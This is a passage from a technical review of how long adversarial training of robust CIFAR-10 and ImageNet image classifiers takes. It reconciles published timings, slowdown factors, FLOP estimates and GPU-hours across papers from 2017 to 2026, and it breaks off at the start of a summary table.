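The YOPO timings fail the same check. The times of the three PGD runs rise almost linearly with the number of steps, but the fixed part of that line is almost twice the time of the standard run. The standard run may have been shorter, since Zhang and colleagues did not train every method for the same number of epochs. They used 105 with PGD and 40 with YOPO. If the standard run made only about half as many updates as the PGD runs, a standard run of equal length would have taken about 451 minutes. The slowdown for ten steps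 would then be 6.0 instead of 11.6, close to the 6.2 and 6.7 that Gupta and colleagues measured.

Alternatively, the runs may have been equally long and the PGD code may have done extra work. Each attack step added 226 minutes to the run, almost as much as the whole standard run took. The PGD times fit K + 2 gradient computations per update instead of K + 1, which would happen if, for instance, the program also ran a forward and backward pass on the clean images. The timings fit both explanations, and under either one, the measured factor of 11.6 is close to the K + 1 rule's prediction of 11 only by coincidence.

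### Why the timings depart from the counts

Direct measurements support only one of the likely causes, an underused GPU. The others are inferences from how training programs work, and the timings are consistent with them but don't prove them.

Skipping the weight gradients during the attack can lower r from 1 to about 0.67 if running time is proportional to the number of operations. That is not enough to explain the lower values of 0.52 and 0.57 from Gupta and colleagues, 0.49 from Johnson and Rim, and 0.27 from *Ignition Phase*.

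Skipping the weight gradients could explain part of the 0.77 from Shafahi and colleagues, with overhead at each attack step explaining the rest. Alternatively, their code may have computed the full gradient at every step. In that case, gradients would have taken 621 of the 811 minutes in the standard run, and fixed overhead that doesn't depend on the number of steps would have taken the other 190.

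Data loading and other fixed overhead take the same time per step in standard and adversarial training. They make up a larger share of a standard step, so they lower the measured slowdown factor.

The timings from Gupta and colleagues allow a rough estimate of these fixed costs. Suppose each attack step took exactly two-thirds as long as a gradient computation. The ten attack steps added 5.7 hours to the ResNet-50 run, so the gradient computations for the weight updates took about 0.86 hours. That leaves about 0.24 of the 1.1 hours for everything else, or 6 seconds per epoch. The same calculation for the WideResNet gives about 8 seconds per epoch. Both networks read the same images on the same kind of machine, so their fixed costs should be similar if data loading caused them. Gupta and colleagues rounded their times to a tenth of an hour, so each estimate is uncertain by about 1.5 seconds.

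For *Ignition Phase*, the same calculation gives 11 seconds of fixed overhead in a standard epoch of 19 seconds, which is a large but plausible share. Wang and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from a standard library and changed only its final layer. That version is meant for images of 224 by 224 pixels and shrinks its input early, so it does very little computation on a 32-by-32 image. A fast GPU could finish this work in less time than the program needs to prepare the images and update the weights. Wang and colleagues report the two epoch times but don't explain the low slowdown factor.

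Many programs load the next batch while the GPU is working on the current one. If a standard step finishes before the next batch is ready, the GPU has to wait, but during adversarial training the attack may take long enough for the batch to load. The delay then affects only standard training, which lowers the slowdown factor further and would place the standard run above the line through the PGD runs. The CIFAR-100 runs of Shafahi and colleagues show no sign of this, but Johnson and Rim's timings cannot rule it out. If a real standard epoch on their machine took longer than 5.4 seconds, their true slowdown factors would be lower than those in the table.

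Zhan and colleagues timed a ten-step attack on different numbers of images. With few images, the GPU was underused and adding more hardly changed the time, because most of it was fixed overhead from launching operations on the GPU, allocating memory and synchronising. Above a certain number of images, the time grew in proportion. On one RTX 4090, this threshold was 128 images for ResNet-18 but only 16 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. On four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, the thresholds were 768 and 384. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the exact threshold involves some judgement.

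Below the threshold, operation counts are a poor guide to running time, and halving the operations in each step may save very little time. However, an underused GPU does not necessarily make adversarial training faster relative to standard training, because every attack step also has overhead. Running time then depends on how many separate operations the program launches. A weight update launches more of them than an attack step that skips the weight gradients, which may be why r was only about 0.5 for Johnson and Rim's small network and batches of 30. Zhan and colleagues did not measure r. To estimate how much time their method saves, they assume that a ten-step PGD attack takes ten times as long as a weight update, as in the K + 1 rule.

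Their measurements also imply that stopping the attack early for some images and removing them from the batch saves little time if the batch is already below the threshold.

**Precision and batch size.** Numerical precision can change the slowdown even if both runs use the same setting. Suppose a standard step takes 10 milliseconds to load data and 30 to compute, and each attack step adds 20. Standard training then takes 40 milliseconds per update and ten-step training takes 240, a factor of 6. If lower precision halves the computation time but not the loading time, the updates take 25 and 125 milliseconds and the factor falls to 5. A larger batch also changes the balance between fixed overhead and computation, because it spreads the launch overhead over more images. If the standard and adversarial runs use different precision or batch sizes, the measured factor reflects that difference as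 well as the attack.

A timed slowdown factor is the best available forecast for someone who plans to use the same code, network and hardware. It is much less reliable for adversarial training in general, because a faster GPU or a slower disk can change it while the algorithm stays the same. The total time of a run may also include testing and saving the network. Timing alone cannot separate the causes above, since several combinations of them produce the same factor. Separating them takes further runs that change one thing at a time, such as keeping all the images in GPU memory or switching off the weight gradients during the attack.

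### How one paper reached "close to 100x"

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states that adversarial training can take close to 100 times as long as standard training. Each experiment ran on one RTX 2080 Ti. On MNIST, standard training took 39.7 seconds and training with a 40-step attack took 3,933 seconds, a factor of 99. On CIFAR-10, standard training of WideResNet-34-10 took 55 minutes and training with a ten-step attack took 2,027 minutes, a factor of 37. Both factors are far above the 41 and 11 predicted by the K + 1 rule.

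The main reason is that Zheng and colleagues compared the time until the model converged, not the time for an equal number of updates. They also split the adversarial time into generating the attacks and training on the attacked images, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Dataset | Standard run | Training part of the adversarial run | Attack part | Training part ÷ standard run | Adversarial total ÷ training part |
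|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, K = 40 | 39.7 s | 210 s | 3,723 s | 5.3 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10, K = 10 | 55 min | 214 min | 1,813 min | 3.9 | 9.5 |

If a weight update takes the same time in both kinds of training, the adversarial runs made about 5.3 times as many updates as the standard run on MNIST and 3.9 times as many on CIFAR-10. The attack slowed each update by a factor of 18.7 on MNIST and 9.5 on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the two effects gives the total slowdowns of 99 and 37. The slowdown per update on CIFAR-10 is between the values from the two counting rules, and the one on MNIST is below both. Each attack step on MNIST took 0.44 times as long as the training part of an update, similar to the 0.49 from Johnson and Rim's small MNIST network.

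Shorter attacks on CIFAR-10 confirm that the attack steps do not explain the whole slowdown. Zheng and colleagues report training times of 435 minutes with one attack step, 785 with three and 1,140 with five. A single step should at most double the training time, but the one-step run took 7.9 times as long as their standard run. Together with the ten-step run, these times almost perfectly fit a line of 256 + 177K minutes, where K is the number of attack steps. The fixed 256 minutes is more than four times the length of the standard run. It is also about 40 minutes longer than the training part in the table, which suggests that some of the attack time did not depend on the number of steps.

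Time to convergence depends on the learning-rate schedule and on when the researcher decides to stop, so it cannot be used to test a rule about how much compute each update takes. It is still reasonable to measure, since a robust network may need more updates than an ordinary one before its accuracy stops improving. For a fixed number of epochs, the slowdown on the CIFAR-10 setup of Zheng and colleagues should be closer to 9.5-fold than to 37-fold. The 100-fold slowdown applies to a 40-step attack on a small MNIST network, with about five times as many updates as the standard run.

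## Reported training costs of robust CIFAR models

The total compute for adversarial training depends on the slowdown factor, the size of the network, and the number of images processed during training. In CIFAR-10 research, network size and the number of images have grown far more than the number of attack steps. The largest run below used roughly 1,000 times as many operations as an ordinary 100-epoch run with the same ten attack steps.

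### The seven-step model of 2017

The oldest training times still cited are for the seven-step CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its robust accuracy of 45.8% against twenty-step PGD is far below later results, but papers on faster training still use the network as their slow baseline. They give its training time as "about four days", 5,418 minutes or 4,965.71 minutes. All three figures come from papers by other groups, the first two from Shafahi and colleagues, whose equivalent run on CIFAR-100 took 5,157 minutes.

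The training time of 4,965.71 minutes comes from Wong and colleagues, who ran the public code of Mądry's group on one RTX 2080 Ti. In their introduction, they attribute a rounded "80 hours" to the 2017 paper, but they explain in a footnote that they measured the time on their own hardware. They seem to have timed one epoch and multiplied, rather than timing a complete run. They list 205 epochs at 1,456.22 seconds each, which would make 4,975 minutes. The published total corresponds to 204.6 epochs, or almost exactly 80,000 weight updates with batches of 128. The same calculation reproduces their 674.39 minutes for Free-8 to within a hundredth of a minute.

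Wong and colleagues' seven-step time is 8% below the 5,418 minutes and 4% below the 5,157. The most likely reason is that they used different GPUs, because Free-8 also took 14% less time on their machine, at 674 minutes instead of 785. A faster GPU alone, though, should have shortened both methods by about the same proportion. The remaining difference is not much more than the 5% by which equally long runs by Shafahi and colleagues differed. The figures therefore agree quite well, and the 2017 model took between 83 and 90 GPU-hours on the hardware of 2019 and 2020. Wong and colleagues quoted the figure to contrast it with their six-minute model, which used a different network and a much shorter training recipe.

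### Generated images and larger networks

A generative model can add millions of images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. On the benefit of large generated datasets, Bartoldson and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues) and *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues). Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, then reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights. The attack used in training did not get longer over this period. Bartoldson and colleagues describe ten steps as common practice and used ten themselves.

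The best network in "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies", a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, which is equivalent to 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs. Three generators supplied 100 million images each, and training went through two of these sets about one and a half times each and the third about twice. Training also used one real image for every seven generated ones, so each CIFAR-10 image was used about 1,250 times.

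Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for this run at over 10²¹ operations. They also give a formula for estimating it:

> training FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D

In the formula 7,822ND, N is the number of weights and D is the number of images seen, counting repeats. The formula was within 1% of the measured count in more than 9,000 observations from the paper's training runs. Researchers who train language models use a similar rule with 6 in place of 7,822. The 6 comes from three forward passes' worth of computation, with two operations per weight in each pass.

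The constant is so much larger here because each ten-step TRADES update takes as many operations as 27 forward passes, instead of 3, and because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. A WideResNet has three groups of layers, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions, and each group has about four times as many weights as the one before. The average number of positions per weight is therefore (1 × 1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64) / 21, or about 146. Multiplying 27 passes by 2 operations by 146 positions gives about 7,900, which is within about 1% of the fitted constant.

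This formula gives an estimate of a run's compute from only the network, the number of images seen and the type of attack. For example, training a WideResNet-70-16 takes 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations per 100 million images. The formula holds only for WideResNets trained on CIFAR-sized images with TRADES and a ten-step attack, but it can be adapted to another method by replacing the 27 with that method's pass count.

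The table uses it to compare the 2017 model with the best model of 2024. The weight counts are estimates, scaled from networks of similar shape that Bartoldson and colleagues list.

| | 2017 model | 2024 model | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images seen | 10.2 million | 500 million | 49× |
| Weights | about 45 million | about 365 million | 8× |
| Forward passes per image | 17 | 27 | 1.6× |
| Total operations | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | about 630× |

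Only the factor of 1.6 comes from changes to the attack or the loss, and part of it is due to the switch to TRADES rather than the three extra steps. If the 2017 code computed unused weight gradients during the attack, its count would be 24 passes per image, which would lower the factor to 1.1 and the total increase to about 450-fold. Under either count, more images and a larger network account for nearly all the growth.

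Bartoldson and colleagues expect the number of weights and the number of training images to keep growing together. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted curves to the results. With good generated images, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to train about three times as many weights on three times as many images. With the worst images they tested, it is to train about five times as many weights on twice as many images, because more poor images add little.

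The gains from this growth are small. If Wang, Pang and colleagues showed their network 100 million images, or 2,000 ordinary epochs, then the best run of 2024 used about seven times as many operations as theirs and raised robust accuracy by three percentage points. According to the fitted curves, matching the roughly 90% that people score on such attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations.

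### A saving of 20%, measured in operations

Bartoldson and colleagues also claim to have matched the robust accuracy of Wang, Pang and colleagues' model with 20% fewer training operations, using a network that needs 70% fewer operations to classify an image. They concluded from their curves that the earlier network was too large for its training budget, so they trained a smaller one on more images. The saving came from this change, not from the attack or the loss. If each forward pass takes 0.3 times as many operations and the whole run takes 0.8 times as many, the smaller network must have been trained on about 2.7 times as many images.

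A related run tested the same idea on a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained with as many operations as the earlier network. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the earlier network. This is good evidence for the claim, because the result of a new training run matched a prediction from the fitted curves.

The time saving could be less than 20%, or zero. The smaller network has 82 layers instead of 70, each half as wide, so it may use less of the GPU's capacity. Only timing both networks on the same machine would settle this.

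Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network from its best size raises the training operations needed for the same result by only about 10%. The smaller network might therefore be a better choice if it will classify many images after training, since it uses fewer operations per image.

### The uncounted cost of generating images

The formula covers only the training loop, so it leaves out the operations used to generate the images. The generators for the best run needed 18 or 20 sampling steps per image, and each step runs the generator network at least once. Training the classifier took the equivalent of about 45 forward passes for each distinct generated image, since each update takes 27 per image and many of the 500 million images seen were repeats. Generation would add about 43% to the total if a pass through the generator took as many operations as a pass through this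 very large classifier, and about 4% if it took a tenth as many.

The omission matters more for the 20% claim, because the smaller network saved training operations by using more images. If the earlier network again saw 100 million images and had 50 million distinct generated images available, the smaller network would have seen about 270 million, about 236 million of them generated. At 20 steps each, the 186 million additional generated images would take 3.7 billion generator passes, and the training saving is about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Generation would cancel that saving if each pass took more than about 11 billion operations, roughly half of what the WideResNet-82-8 uses to classify one image. The claim therefore holds for someone who already has the images, but may not hold for someone who has to generate them.

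Bartoldson and colleagues generated 490 million images in all and used them across 238 training runs, so each run's share of the generation compute was small. A group training only one network from scratch would have to count the compute for generating the whole dataset, and for training the generator too if no suitable one existed.

### From operations to GPU-hours

Converting operations to GPU-hours requires the peak speed of the GPU, P, in operations per second, and the utilisation, u, which is the share of that speed the program actually sustains:

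> GPU-hours = FLOPs / (P × u × 3,600)

Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ operations with about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 GPUs, using TF32, a number format that trades some precision for speed. That is about 420 trillion operations per second for each GPU. In the table, that rate is the peak speed, and the utilisation varies.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10²¹ operations | GPU-hours for the best 2024 run (1.4 × 10²¹) |
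|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 660 | 950 |
| 50% | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 2,200 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 3,300 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 6,600 | 9,500 |

The estimated GPU-hours are inversely proportional to utilisation, so they vary fivefold if utilisation could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. No real program reaches 100%, because a network also spends time on normalisation, activation functions and moving data, which add few operations. The top row is therefore a lower bound, and a budget based on it would be much too small. The estimate also depends on the assumed peak speed, which differs between number formats on the same GPU, so a conversion that doesn't name the format is hard to check.

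### GPU-hours in a 2026 paper

Much research on adversarial training still happens at a far smaller scale. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports GPU-hours per epoch for nine methods, all measured on an RTX 4090 with the same software. The paper's method, HICAT, adds to the usual attack a second search for a small change that makes the network more confident in the correct answer. HICAT then corrects for confidence that comes from the image's background and trains the network to give similar outputs on the attacked version.

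Each CIFAR-10 run lasts 100 epochs with a ten-step attack. The totals below multiply the published time per epoch by 100.

| Network | TRADES, per epoch | HICAT, per epoch | HICAT, 100 epochs | HICAT, robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 2.9 | 50.25% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.161 | 0.176 | 17.6 | 54.56% |
| Inception-V3 | 0.188 | 0.204 | 20.4 | 53.10% |

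On the WideResNet, all nine methods took between 16 and 21 GPU-hours. The slowest, Feature Separation and Recalibration, took 20.5 GPU-hours and reached 51.74%, less than several faster methods. Training time depended much more on the network than on the method, since every method took five to seven times as long on the WideResNet as on ResNet-18.

HICAT's 9% overhead over TRADES on the WideResNet is lower than its operation count would suggest. Even a one-step search for the second change would take two forward passes' worth of operations. The method also needs the network's outputs on the changed image and on its background, which brings the total to at least four extra passes on top of the 27 for TRADES, or 15%. Luo and colleagues explain that they process the different versions of an image together in one GPU pass. That helps when a GPU has spare capacity, but Zhan and colleagues found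 that a slightly deeper WideResNet fills an RTX 4090 with only 16 images. Fixed overhead in each epoch or a more efficient implementation of the attack could also explain part of the difference. The timing is still useful for planning, but a different implementation of HICAT may not have the same overhead.

These hours exclude training the small network that evaluates the background, which Luo and colleagues report separately as 0.041 GPU-hours, a negligible amount. They also exclude the original training of the robust ResNet-18 from RobustBench that HICAT uses to locate the main object in each image. Replacing that ResNet-18 with a large segmentation model raised robust accuracy to 56.10%, but Luo and colleagues say segmentation then required substantially more compute.

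The compute used in their experiments with generated images is harder to estimate because the length of an epoch is unclear. With 200,000 generated images added to CIFAR-10, HICAT reached 61.32% on the WideResNet-28-10 after 100 epochs. The network trained on 5 million images in about 18 GPU-hours if an epoch still meant 50,000 images, or on 25 million in about 88 GPU-hours if it meant all 250,000. Luo and colleagues compare this with the 2021 networks of Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, which they list at 2,000 epochs. If those were 50,000-image epochs, they total 100 million images, and HICAT's run was shorter by a factor of 20 or 4.

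The next table lists the main runs by date. The operation counts come from the formula, and the two rows marked with an asterisk assume that the 2023 network was trained on 100 million images.

| Model | Attack steps | Images seen | Training compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017, WideResNet-32-10 | 7 | 10.2 million | 83–90 GPU-hours in later timings; about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 45.8%, twenty-step PGD |
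| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023, WideResNet-70-16* | 10 | 100 million | about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 70.69%, AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, WideResNet-82-8* | 10 | about 340 million | about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 71.59%, AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | 10 | 500 million | about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 73.71%, AutoAttack |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 5 million | 17.6 GPU-hours on an RTX 4090; at least 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 54.56%, AutoAttack |

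The 2026 timings also provide a check on the conversion to GPU-hours, because they give a measured speed instead of an assumed utilisation. By the formula, one epoch of TRADES on a WideResNet-28-10, which has about 37 million weights, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Luo and colleagues measured 0.161 hours for it on an RTX 4090, so the GPU completed about 25 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10²¹ operations would take about 11,000 hours, compared with 2,200 on the faster GPU in the earlier example at 30% utilisation. If the code computed unused weight gradients during the attack, the GPU actually completed about 34 trillion operations per second, and code that skipped those gradients would need about 8,000 hours at that speed.

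The best run of 2024 would take about 16,000 hours at 25 trillion operations per second, or nearly two years on a single RTX 4090. The 100-epoch TRADES run takes 16 hours on the same GPU. A larger network would probably use the GPU more fully, which would shorten the longer run somewhat. Both runs use the same loss and the same ten attack steps, and removing the attack and TRADES would reduce the compute for either run by only a factor of about nine.

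## Reported training costs of robust ImageNet models

The standard ImageNet training set covers 1,000 classes and has about 1.28 million photographs, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. Networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels, so an epoch covers more than 1,200 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 epoch. The difference in compute is much smaller, because ImageNet networks shrink the image in their first layers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists 4.1 billion operations for a forward pass of ResNet-50, counting each multiplication and its addition as one. By the same count, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a seven-step attack needs about 6.6 billion for one image. An ImageNet epoch with ResNet-50 therefore takes only about 16 times as many operations as a CIFAR-10 epoch with that network.

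Early expectations were far more pessimistic. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) estimated that adversarial training on ImageNet would take over 1,500 days on one TITAN GPU, too long to attempt. The estimate was based on a ten-step attack that took about two hours on the ImageNet test images. It assumed that ImageNet would need 100 times as many attacked images as the roughly nine million Mądry's group had used for CIFAR-10. That would be 700 epochs, while the ImageNet runs below lasted between 15 and 300. At the same attack speed, 110 epochs would take about 235 days.

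### The first multi-step runs

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow were the first to report multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained Inception-v3 on 53 P100 GPUs, three of which were backups, and the network converged in about six days. That is roughly 7,600 GPU-hours, or 7,200 without the backups. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the training attack had ten steps.

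With plain PGD training, the network classified 3.9% of images correctly under the strongest attacks that Kannan and colleagues tried, which changed colour values by up to 16/255. Adding a loss term that pulls together the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image raised this to 27.9%. Wong and colleagues list this method, which took 7,600 GPU-hours, among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated.

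In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained models for 110 epochs on 128 V100 GPUs, using a 30-step attack with a bound of 16/255. Training took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152, or about 4,860 and 6,660 GPU-hours. The ResNet-152 model was 39.2% accurate under a 2,000-step attack.

The published slowdown factors for these two projects come from counting passes, not from timing standard training runs. Shafahi and colleagues use the K + 1 rule to get 11 for the ten-step attack and 31 for the 30-step attack. Xie and colleagues put their own factor at about 30. If the code skipped the unused weight gradients, the factors counted in operations would be 7.7 for the ten-step attack and 21 for the 30-step attack.

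The ResNet-101 run took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming each of 141 million images took the compute of 63 forward passes. The best CIFAR-10 run of 2024 used about ten times as many operations, so ImageNet training does not necessarily take more compute than CIFAR-10 training, even with three times as many attack steps.

### Free-4 and two-step training

Shafahi and colleagues trained robust ResNet-50 models on ImageNet using one workstation with four P100 GPUs. They set the perturbation bound to 4/255 and trained with both Free-4, which repeats each batch four times, and ordinary two-step PGD.

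| Method | Minutes | GPU-hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free-4 | 3,016 | 201 | 60.2% | 31.8% |
| Two-step PGD | 10,435 | 696 | 64.1% | 36.3% |

Free-4 should take about as long as standard training. The two-step run took 3.46 times as long as Free-4, more than the factor of 3 from the K + 1 rule or the factor of 2.3 from the operation count. On CIFAR-100, the same group's two-step training took only 2.5 times as long as standard training.

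Image loading could explain part of the excess. Free-4 reads each batch once and uses it for four updates, whereas two-step PGD reads a new batch for every update. But if the attack steps followed the K + 1 rule and only loading added time, reading a batch would have to take more than three times as long as a gradient computation. That seems too slow for loading to be the whole explanation, and the published times are not enough to identify what else differed.

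Free-4 was also 4.5 percentage points less robust. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed this gap by applying Free-4 to ResNet-152, which reached 36.0% and took about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50. Training it took roughly 480 GPU-hours, so at nearly equal robustness the saving falls from a factor of 3.5 to 1.4. The larger network also needs more compute to classify each image.

### The 12-hour model

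Wong and colleagues cut the training time of a robust ResNet-50 to 12.14 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, or 49 GPU-hours. They used one-step FGSM with a random start and trained for only 15 epochs, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. They also used mixed precision, doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and increased the image size during training.

| Phase | Epochs | Image size | Minutes per epoch, mixed precision | Minutes per epoch, single precision |
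|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 160 pixels | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 352 pixels | 53.4 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 3 | entire image | 95.9 | 114.5 |

Wong and colleagues compare these 12 hours with about 50 for Free-4. They reran Free-4 on their own machine, which removes the difference in hardware, and it took 52.2 hours in single precision and 38.8 in mixed precision. Their FGSM run took 14.6 hours in single precision. FGSM was therefore 3.6 times as fast with both methods in single precision and 3.2 times as fast with both in mixed precision. The headline comparison gives 4.3 because it uses mixed precision for FGSM and single precision for Free-4.

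Most of the remaining saving comes from computing fewer gradients. Free-4 computed as many gradients as 92 standard epochs, while 15 epochs of FGSM compute as many as 30, a reduction by a factor of 3.1. Changing the image size saved little time because the short epochs on small images roughly offset the long ones on large images. At Free-4's image size, an FGSM epoch should take twice as long as a 25-minute Free-4 epoch, so 15 of them would take about 12.6 hours in mixed precision, half an hour longer than the actual run. The image-size schedule may still have helped indirectly if it let the network converge in fewer epochs.

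Under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, FGSM and Free-4 were about equally robust at a bound of 2/255, with accuracies of 43.4% and 43.3%. At 4/255, FGSM was slightly less robust, with 30.2% against 31.1%. The gap was larger on clean images, where FGSM's accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5.0 points lower at 4/255.

### Why the early runs are hard to compare

Reported training time fell from 7,600 GPU-hours in early 2018 to 49 in 2020, a factor of about 160. The attacks, bounds, networks and GPUs all changed over that period, so most of the reduction was not on the same task.

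**Targeted and untargeted attacks.** Kannan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used targeted attacks, which push an image towards one particular wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues and Wong and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can often succeed easily by making the model confuse two of them. Kannan and colleagues considered such errors not very meaningful, so they preferred targeted attacks. Both kinds take one forward and one backward pass per step, so the choice hardly affects training time. It does affect measured accuracy, and 39% under a targeted attack at 16/255 cannot be ranked against 36% under an untargeted one at 4/255.

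The bound on perturbation size does not change the compute of each attack step, but it affects how many steps are useful. Xie and colleagues moved each colour value by one level per step, so the attack needed at least 16 steps to reach the bound from the original image. With a bound of 4/255 and steps of two levels, two steps are enough to reach it.

**Processors.** The 30-step ResNet-101 run took seven times as many GPU-hours as the two-step ResNet-50 run. It required about 21 times as many operations, if the two-step run lasted 92 epochs like Free-4. The attack accounts for a factor of 9, the network for 1.9 and the number of epochs for 1.2. Each V100 therefore completed about three times as many operations per hour as each P100. Newer GPUs do not always bring such a gain, as Free-4 took 50.3 hours on four P100s and 52.2 on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs in single precision. Switching to mixed precision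 therefore saved more time than changing the GPU.

### Fewer steps and pre-trained weights

Later work has mostly used untargeted attacks at 4/255 with one to three steps. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Their largest model reached 47.6% under AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues list these models as trained for 110 epochs with one attack step, so the K + 1 factor is only 2.

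Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to find a good training recipe. They estimate that the same search on the full dataset, with a somewhat larger network, would take "2632 TPUv3 hours", or 179 days on one of Google's TPU processors. These figures are inconsistent, since 2,632 hours is only 110 days and 179 days is 4,296 hours. If the estimate covers all 32 models, one run would take about 82 or 134 TPU-hours, depending on which figure is used.

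Singh and colleagues trained with two or three steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that chooses its own step size. Their best model, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B with a modified first stage, reached 56.3% robust accuracy at the training image size after 250 epochs with three steps. The same network reached 54.4% after 50 epochs with two steps. Extending the two-step training to 250 epochs took five times as much compute and added 1.8 points. Using a third step increased the number of gradient computations by a third but added only 0.14 points, or seven of the 5,000 test images, so there is little reason to use longer attacks at this bound.

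Starting from networks that already classified clean images well also saved adversarial epochs. A smaller ConvNeXt reached 37.1% after 50 epochs from random weights and 41.6% from trained ones. With trained weights, heavy data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images, raised the result to 46.5%. The same augmentation had made training fail from random weights.

Whether this reduces the total compute depends on whether the count includes training the starting weights. Singh and colleagues count 220 gradient computations per training image for the small ConvNeXt of Debenedetti and colleagues, which reached 44.4%. Their own version, with the modified first stage, needed 100 with one attack step and reached 46.4%. But they first trained that network for 100 standard epochs, because no trained weights existed for the new first stage. Including those epochs brings the total to 200,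 and most of the network had started from public weights trained by others. With two attack steps, the total is 250 and the network reached 47.5%. The modified network is more accurate, but it halves the compute only for someone who can download a suitable starting network.

Singh and colleagues report using about 20,000 GPU-hours for the whole project, on groups of eight A100s, but do not give the time for any single run. Their main comparisons include 37 adversarial runs. Dividing the hours among these runs in proportion to their gradient computations and network sizes gives the 56.3% model 16% of the total, or about 3,200 GPU-hours. This estimate is probably too high, because smaller experiments and testing also used some of the time.

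### Pre-training on small images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used far more compute and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best. Their largest network, ViT-g/14, is a vision transformer with about one billion weights. They first trained it on 5.12 billion web images, counting repeats, at 84 by 84 pixels with a two-step attack. They then trained it on 38.4 million images at 224 by 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 by 336, with a three-step attack.

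Nearly all the saving came from the small images. ViT-g/14 uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an 84-pixel image has 36 patches, a 224-pixel image 256 and a 336-pixel image 576. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. Pre-training at 336 pixels would have taken about 16 times as much compute, while a third attack step would have added only about 33%. Wang and colleagues say that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. That matches the calculation for 336 pixels, but at the more usual 224 pixels the factor would be about 9.

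Experiments with a smaller transformer tested how these shortcuts affect robustness. Pre-training at 112 instead of 224 pixels took a quarter of the compute and reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in pre-training halved the compute of that stage and left accuracy at 52.5%.

Because this pre-training uses so little compute per image, the second stage makes up a relatively large share of the total. In the smaller model's default recipe, the first stage used 256 million images at 112 pixels with one attack step, and the second used 38.4 million at 224 pixels with three steps. By the K + 1 rule, the second stage took about 1.2 times as much compute as the first. Wang and colleagues put it at around 60% of the first, which accounts for the larger images but apparently not for the extra attack steps.

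The reported total for ViT-g/14 is 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 12 times the figure for the previous best model. This total is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 totals. For the best model of Singh and colleagues, for example, the listed 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations equal 320 million images times 16 billion operations times four. The count therefore includes one forward pass for each attack step and each weight update but no backward passes, and it treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation. If backward passes are included and additions are counted separately, ViT-g/14 needed about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly twice as many as the best CIFAR-10 run of 2024.

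Wang and colleagues do not report GPU-hours for this run, but they say training at this scale typically takes thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days. The run would take about 33,000 GPU-hours at 25 trillion operations per second, the speed measured on an RTX 4090 for CIFAR-10 training, and about 8,300 GPU-hours at 100 trillion operations per second.

### GPU-hours side by side

The table lists reported times first and estimates last.

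| Run | Network | Attack steps and type | Bound | Processors | Hours | GPU-hours |
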